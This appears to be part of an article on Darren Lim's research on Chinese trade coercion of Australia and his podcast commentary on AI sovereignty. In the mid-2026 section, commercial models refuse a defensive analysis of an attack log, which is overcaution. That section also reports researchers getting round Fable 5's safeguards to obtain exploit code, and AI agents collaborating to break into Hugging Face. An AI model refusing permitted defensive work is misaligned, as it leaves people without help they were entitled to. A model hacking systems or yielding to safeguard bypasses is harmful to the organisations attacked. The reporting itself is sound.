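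Lobster exporters could redirect very little in this way, because China dominated world demand. Before the restriction, 96 percent of Australia's lobster exports went to China, which bought 82 percent of all lobster traded worldwide. Direct sales to China fell to zero in six months, while sales elsewhere rose by more than 1,000 percent. Most of that increase went to Hong Kong, and smugglers took live lobsters from there to the mainland by truck and speedboat. The paper calls this deflection, and it worked because Chinese diners still wanted Australian lobster and had no close substitute.

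The percentages make the recovery look more complete than it was. If an industry earns $96 of every $100 from China and $4 elsewhere, an elevenfold rise in sales elsewhere brings in only $44. The smuggling reduced the loss considerably, but on this rough arithmetic lobster exporters were still earning less than half of what they had earned before.

Some exporters changed the product instead. China was also the dominant buyer of logs, so timber companies chipped the logs and sold them to China, where wood chips faced no barrier. The value of wood chip exports to China rose by 270 percent. The tariffs on wine covered only bottles, so winemakers could have shipped in bulk, but few did, partly because they feared damaging the reputation of Australian wine.

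Australia's total goods exports to China fell by 2 percent in 2020, helped by strong sales of iron ore, which China did not restrict. Many of the sanctioned industries increased their worldwide sales. However, these figures measure value, and world commodity prices were rising. For example, a record harvest and strong prices lifted barley exports, but farmers would probably have earned more with access to the Chinese market. The paper does not estimate this lost income.

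Other studies estimated the losses. Wickes, Adams and Brown (2021), in *Economic Coercion by China*, put forgone export revenue at about US$4.9 billion between July 2020 and February 2021, almost half of it from coal. *Chinese trade sanctions against Australia* (2024) estimates gross losses in the Chinese market at A$3 billion in 2020, rising to A$31 billion in 2022. These estimates do not contradict Ferguson, Waldron and Lim, because they are based on Australia's lost share of the Chinese market and do not subtract what exporters earned elsewhere. They do show that "modest" describes the effect on the national economy better than the effect on a winery that relied on Chinese customers.

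The result suggests that buying a large share of another country's exports does not by itself give a government power over that country. China acted alone, so Australia could still sell to the rest of the world market. The theory of weaponised interdependence holds that states gain coercive power by controlling the hubs of economic networks. Ferguson, Waldron and Lim also use the case to limit the theory's scope, since bulk commodities have no such hub.

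By the same reasoning, the result may not hold elsewhere. A maker of specialised components may have few other buyers and machinery that can make nothing else, although it may also be harder for its customers to replace. The Australian case is also about losing customers, which is a different problem from losing a critical supply. Even for Australia, the outcome might have been worse if commodity prices had been falling.

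### Who imposed the restrictions

China's restrictions also did less damage than they might have because some were poorly targeted. Barley tariffs cost China more than they cost Australia, according to the Australian government's agricultural forecasters, and China did not restrict Australian dairy, although the industry relied heavily on Chinese buyers. In *Exploring the Domestic Foundations of Chinese Economic Sanctions*, Waldron, Lim and Ferguson (2022) looked for an explanation inside the Chinese state by tracing each restriction back to the agency that seemed to have started it.

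The table combines these apparent origins with the responses of Australian exporters from the earlier paper.

| Product | Where the restriction seems to have begun | How exporters adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | Central agencies in Beijing | Sold to India, Japan and South Korea |
| Cotton | Central agencies in Beijing | Sold to Bangladesh, Vietnam and Indonesia |
| Barley | A Chinese trade body, with support from the agriculture ministry | Sold to Thailand, Mexico and Saudi Arabia; some farmers changed crops |
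| Wine | An association of Chinese winemakers | Stored some wine and found limited new sales |
| Beef | Customs at Shanghai's port | Used abattoirs that still had licences; rebuilt herds |
| Lobster | Customs at Shanghai's airport | Sold through Hong Kong |
| Logs | Customs in Guangdong province | Sold wood chips; delayed cutting |

The barley tariffs are the clearest sign that coercion was not China's only motive. The investigation that led to them opened in 2018, well before the argument about COVID-19, and China wanted to rely less on any one country for food. Chinese brewers who used Australian barley objected, but the commerce ministry overruled them. Chinese winemakers had complained for years that Australian wine was taking their market, so the dispute gave them a good opportunity.

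The evidence for local initiative is weaker for beef, lobster and logs. The restrictions began at particular ports and spread unevenly. Ambitious officials showing their patriotism could have produced this pattern, but so could a quiet order from Beijing that some ports carried out faster than others, which Waldron and colleagues do not rule out. A political scientist writing for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, found that some local leaders join in economic retaliation enthusiastically while others protect the foreign businesses in their area, which helps explain why Chinese coercion is not more effective.

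If officials and industries had their own reasons for a restriction, they may want to keep it after the diplomatic dispute cools. Waldron and colleagues therefore warned in October 2022 against expecting the restrictions to end quickly, although people were already predicting a quick end to those on coal. The warning was broadly right, as China did not remove the barley tariffs until August 2023 or the wine tariffs until March 2024, each time after Australia had brought a WTO case and then agreed to suspend it. The last restrictions ended in December 2024.

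### From market to state in Australian policy

While exporters were adjusting largely on their own, the Australian government was becoming more willing to intervene. *Between market and state* (Ferguson, Lim and Herscovitch, 2023) traces that change. The paper defines economic statecraft more broadly than usual, as anything a state does in the economy, at home or abroad, to create or prevent effects on national security. This includes blocking a foreign takeover, even if the government is not trying to change another country's behaviour.

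They then divide such measures by method. A market-based measure reduces the state's control over trade and ties governments to common rules, in the belief that open markets make a country safer. A state-based measure restricts or bypasses the market and lets ministers decide case by case. From the 1980s Australia strongly preferred market-based measures. It pushed for freer trade in agriculture and relied on world markets for fuel. For long periods it kept less than the 90-day oil reserve that the International Energy Agency requires.

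Australia's policy on critical minerals, which manufacturers need for batteries, magnets and weapons, has changed considerably. Around 2010 the Australian rare earths company Lynas was struggling and survived with a US$250 million loan from Japan, while the Australian government did not intervene. In 2022 the government lent A$1.25 billion to Iluka Resources for a rare earths plant, and Iluka said it would not have gone ahead without the loan. Ministers openly described the programme as a response to China's dominance.

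Investment policy also changed. From 2016 the government blocked Chinese bids for an electricity network, a gas pipeline company, a dairy business and a construction company. In 2018 it became the first government to exclude Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks. Chinese investment in Australia fell from US$11.5 billion in 2016 to US$585 million in 2021, though Chinese investment was also falling worldwide.

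James Laurenceson, director of the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, warns against reading too much into such changes. Laurenceson (2024) distinguishes realism, which stresses power and national interest, from liberalism, which expects trade and international rules to restrain states, in the *Journal of Contemporary China*. He accepts that Australia's defence policy has become more realist but sees only a modest shift in economic policy, far short of the American effort to hold back Chinese technology.

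He counts seven publicly known refusals of Chinese investment since 2016, against 200 to 300 approvals in a typical recent year. He adds that many of the state-based measures give companies incentives to develop alternatives and do not restrict trade with China. Closely in line with Lim's work, he also argues that Australia's allies did not protect it from the 2020 restrictions, and that American companies took the largest share of the sales it lost. In his view, open markets and WTO procedures helped more, so Canberra has practical reasons to keep supporting them.

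The disagreement between the two articles is smaller than it looks, partly because they measure different things. A loan to a rare earths plant is clearly state-based, but a government can make one and still want more trade with China. Ferguson, Lim and Herscovitch also chose the most prominent cases in which ministers had appealed to security. Those cases can show that policy changed, but not how much of Australia's trade and investment was affected. Laurenceson's count is better evidence of that, although it misses investors who never applied because they expected a refusal. In a later talk, Lim described the subject as a continuing tension between the two approaches. Victoria University of Wellington's *State vs Market Tensions in Australian Economic Statecraft* (2023) advertised the talk as covering what "has and has not changed".

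### Cooperation on economic security

Since 2025 Lim has worked with Ferguson and Viking Bohman on how Asian governments cooperate on economic security. In 2023 Bohman was an analyst at the Swedish National China Centre and a doctoral student at Tufts University, according to the Lowy Institute's *Viking Bohman*. That year he and Ferguson argued that countries responding together to Chinese coercion should "play defence" by helping the target absorb the damage. They expected this to be easier to sustain than retaliation, which would hurt some members of the coalition much more than others and give the worst-hit a reason to leave.

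Bohman and Ferguson also study Chinese sanctions with the political scientist Audrye Wong, without Lim's involvement. Their database, the China Sanctions Monitor, covers more than 200 cases since 2010. Bohman (2025) counted at least 26 Chinese measures against the United States in the trade war of early 2025, including tariffs, export controls and regulatory investigations. Some were informal, but others were open and official.

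That mixture changes the problem Lim and Ferguson described in South Korea. A government that restricts exports openly does not need a pretext such as a fire-safety violation, so a shortage of convenient regulations limits it less. Export controls also cut off supplies rather than customers. Australia's copper and cotton exporters recovered by finding new buyers, but a manufacturer that cannot get a Chinese mineral needs another producer, which may take years and public money to establish.

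## Podcast, policy advice and public statements on AI

Most of Lim's public statements on AI come from *Australia in the World*, the podcast he started in 2018 with Allan Gyngell. Gyngell joined Australia's foreign ministry in 1969 and later ran the Office of National Assessments, the government's intelligence analysis agency. He was the founding director of the Lowy Institute, according to The Strategist's *Allan Gyngell, diplomat, analyst, writer, commentator*, and wrote *Fear of Abandonment*, a history of Australian foreign policy since 1942.

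### The podcast with Allan Gyngell and after him

Lim barely knew Gyngell when he proposed the podcast over coffee in early 2018, he wrote in *Allan Gyngell and "Australia in the World"* (2023). He thought senior officials, serving or retired, did too little to help Australians understand the news. Most offered an occasional newspaper column or a short talk, but Lim wanted to ask follow-up questions. Gyngell, who had recently become head of the Australian Institute of International Affairs, already listened to podcasts and agreed. Their first recording was so bad that they rewrote the episode and recorded it again the next day.

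Lim moved to Lebanon less than six months after the podcast's launch, and he and Gyngell continued it online, with an episode about every two weeks. Lim called himself the "theorist" of the pair. He proposed models of events, and Gyngell tested them against five decades of experience, pointing out, for example, that every Australian government "discovers" India at least once. They sometimes disagreed on air. In September 2021 they debated AUKUS, the agreement with the United States and Britain under which Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

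In a journal article, Lim and Colnaghi (2023) argued that the podcast suited Gyngell's way of thinking and helped open up a political culture in which officials seldom spoke publicly. Lim was judging his own programme, but the guest list supports the claim about officials. The *Australia in the World — Research Wiki*, an unsigned index of the early episodes, lists interviews with Frances Adamson, then head of the foreign ministry, and with a senior defence official.

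Gyngell's last episode, "Cold War 2?", came out on 4 April 2023, and he died on 3 May. Lim has since hosted the podcast alone, in Gyngell's memory, with Hannah Nelson as researcher and audio editor. He interviews journalists, former diplomats and politicians, and in some episodes he gives his own analysis without a guest.

Most of his solo episodes in 2026 were about the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. In April he argued that control of the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, had become Iran's substitute for nuclear weapons. By July he thought the war continued because neither side could make a promise that the other had reason to believe. He ended that episode by arguing that no government could credibly promise any longer not to weaponise the world economy.

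In November 2026 the podcast had 192 episodes and about 802,500 downloads, according to Lim (2026). The average of roughly 4,200 downloads per episode suggests a specialist audience of a few thousand people, although downloads are not the same as listeners.

### Advice and talks

Lim regularly advises governments and companies on economic security, according to his Lowy Institute biography. The biography names no clients, and the claim seems to rest only on Lim's own account. The biography also lists Australia's foreign minister as a regular listener to the podcast, and there is some outside support for this. Penny Wong, the minister since 2022, admitted to being a fan, according to The Mandarin's *Vale Allan Gyngell*, and she was the guest on the hundredth episode. According to the wiki's summary of that episode, she said the podcast informed the Labor Party's foreign policy. Guests tend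 to be polite to their hosts, so her comment is weak evidence of influence.

In April 2024, the month of his presentation on chip controls in Malaysia, Lim led a closed-door discussion of economic statecraft in Singapore for officials, business people and academics. The Australian High Commission hosted it with the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research body, which recorded the event in *Darren Lim talks about economic statecraft with the Australian High Commission* (2024).

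### The "Four Rs" of Australian foreign policy

In *Fear of Abandonment*, Gyngell wrote that every Australian government since the Second World War had combined the American alliance, engagement with the region and support for international rules. Wong still used much the same list in April 2024. In November 2025 she replaced it with region, relationships, rules and resilience, which Lim and Nelson named "the four Rs" in *From Three Strands to Four Rs* (2025).

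The American alliance no longer has its own heading and now comes under relationships, alongside Australia's ties with China, Japan, India and others. Lim and Nelson thought the direction of American policy under President Trump had made the old arrangement "simply untenable", though they insisted that the alliance was still vital. Resilience is the new item, and it brings domestic policy into foreign policy. A country with trusted institutions and a diversified economy is harder to coerce, because pressure on it takes more effort and has less effect. Lim and Nelson interpret all four as ways of managing risk, so that Australia still has choices when a shock arrives.

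They were largely approving and did not discuss what a government should do when the aims conflict. For example, closer integration with American technology could strengthen a relationship but weaken resilience. Lim was more critical a week later in *The "Four Rs" of Australian foreign policy* (2025), an episode with Richard Maude of the Asia Society Policy Institute. He asked whether under-reacting or over-reacting to China was the greater risk for Australia. The two also warned against presenting national security policy as a plan for economic growth.

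### Janet Egan on computing power

Lim's first AI episode of 2026, *AI and policy, both foreign and domestic*, came out on 16 January. His guest was Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She was previously policy director of Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience, as Walker notes in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*.

Egan argued that computing power, or "compute", gives governments a practical way to control AI. People can copy data and algorithms easily, but an advanced model also needs specialised chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, all of which a government can find and regulate. She thought Australia should host the training of the most capable, or "frontier", models because it has land, skilled trades and could produce plenty of renewable energy. Its copyright rules on training data were a major obstacle.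 She approved of the AI Safety Institute in the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 but thought the plan had missed the opportunity to host frontier training.

Egan also argued that Australia could not hedge between Washington and Beijing on AI as it might on critical minerals, because AI has military uses and there was growing evidence of bias in Chinese models. Lim asked the questions and did not endorse her answers in his notes for the episode.

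### Two shocks in mid-2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

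The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but it obeyed the order and trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

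Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order and did not regain it when Fable 5 returned, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. The US commerce secretary also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. This was not economic coercion as Lim's research defines it, because Washington demanded nothing of Australia. American customers lost the models too. The episode still exposed Australia's dependence on American AI, which its universities, hospitals and government agencies had built deeply into their work, according to QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*.

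A month later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. To work out what the agents had done, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI let them finish in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

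### Lim's four questions

Lim took up both events in a solo episode on 27 August. He began with a lecture in which Wong had returned to Gyngell's idea that foreign policy should expand Australia's options. Lim asked how Australia should choose among its options once it had them, and proposed four questions for any national strategy:

1. What do you believe about the world, and how confident are you?
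2. How, exactly, would the policy cause the result you want?
3. What is the realistic alternative?
4. What are you trying to secure, and what would you pay, risk or give up for it?

He applied them to the American alliance, AUKUS, China and Southeast Asia before turning to AI. He thought the loss of Fable and Mythos had revealed an American "off-switch", and that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model was a striking counter-example. He asked whether resilience required Australian models, Australian computing power, closer integration with American technology, some use of Chinese technology, or a mixture. He did not choose among these options in his notes.

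Australia can be very confident that Washington is able to cut off access within hours, because it has done so, but much less confident that Washington would do this to an ally for long. The June order lasted less than three weeks and was not aimed at Australia. The Hugging Face case is also narrower than it first appears, because the commercial models refused under their safety rules and would have refused an American user too. One successful log analysis does not show that a Chinese model could generally replace the best American ones.

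The question about cause and effect is hardest to answer for proposals for local data centres. If a data centre in Sydney runs an American company's model, an order like the one in June still applies, since it covered foreign users everywhere. Local computing power protects Australia only if the operator also has a model that nobody can withdraw. Egan supported hosting for a different reason: she expected a place in the supply chain to give Australia influence in Washington. That would depend on American companies doing enough of their training in Australia for the US government to care.

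The table sets out how each of Lim's options would probably cope with a repeat of the June order.

| Option | Effect of a new American order | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Australian frontier model | It would keep running on chips already in the country | Very high cost, and probably worse than the American models |
| Australian data centres running American models | The models would stop for Australian users | Owning the building gives no control over the model |
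| Closer ties with American companies and officials | Australia might win an exemption | Washington could refuse or change its mind |
| A Chinese open-weight model | It would keep running once downloaded | Worries about bias and security |

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, also from August 2026, favours closer ties. It recommends agreements with American AI companies that guarantee access, and wants Australia to make the same guarantee a condition of building data centres there. Such agreements would help if a company ran short of capacity and had to choose among its customers. They would not have helped in June, when Anthropic disagreed with its government's decision but had to comply. The centre also recommends a technology deal with the American government, which made that decision. Lim's July point about promises applies here too, because the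 government would find it hard to promise convincingly that it would never use the switch again.

The answer depends most on what Australia wants to secure. A hospital that uses AI to summarise records needs uninterrupted service, and a somewhat weaker model on local machines may be good enough. An intelligence agency looking for software flaws before an enemy finds them needs the best model available, which for now means depending on the United States. The cheapest precaution is to test a capable model and have it ready before an emergency, as Hugging Face recommended after its own experience. Larger plans require data centres, and Lim noted that public opposition to these was growing.

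### Sovereignty and the risks of AI, with Tim Watts

Lim recorded his next AI episode on 11 September with Tim Watts, a Labor MP on parliament's new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and it came out the next day. Watts had also been a guest in December 2022, when he was assistant foreign minister. In July Prime Minister Albanese had promised to build AI capability "right here", in a speech that the Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* took as support for home-grown AI. Lim and Watts started from the more modest premise that Australia cannot control every part of the technology.

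Watts separated three things that people call sovereignty: having data centres in Australia, controlling them, and having assured access to the best models. He distinguished training a model from inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Like Egan, he thought hosting large amounts of training could give Australia more influence. They discussed what the country should ask for in return, including computing time for researchers, a role in safety testing, and training for local workers. They stressed that a good relationship with an AI company gives Australia no leverage over the government that regulates the company.

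The conversation began with the dangers of AI. In the previous two weeks, investigators had reported on OpenAI agents that worked together to hack Hugging Face. Researchers inside the leading companies had also warned in that period about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. There was also evidence that people had tried to use advanced models for dangerous biological research. Lim described such risks as "deeply contested, difficult to quantify and potentially very large", and asked how governments and non-specialists should think about them. Possible Australian contributions included safety research and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

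Lim has said little more than this about AI risk itself. In his articles and episode notes, he does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, forecast when AI might surpass people, or take a position on whether companies should pause development. The notes for the Watts episode link to a book on existential risk by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh, but the link does not show that Lim endorses the book. Lim's own arguments about AI concern access, dependence and bargaining power between states, the same subjects as his research on trade and chips.

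### Think tanks and cheap analysis

In his next episode, on 8 November, Lim discussed the purpose of think tanks with Bridi Rice, who founded the Development Intelligence Lab, and John Kunkel of the United States Studies Centre, a former chief of staff to Prime Minister Scott Morrison. The episode, *What are think tanks for*, was still the newest in Apple's podcast listing on 24 November.

AI has made policy analysis much cheaper to produce, and Lim asked what would distinguish a good think tank once reports were no longer scarce. His guests pointed to expertise, trust, original evidence, personal relationships and the training of future policy thinkers. Australian think tanks get little philanthropy and depend heavily on government money, some of which pays for particular reports. If AI can write a passable report in minutes, such reports are probably the least useful thing for a government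 to buy, and the money would do more good paying people to collect evidence that no model already has.
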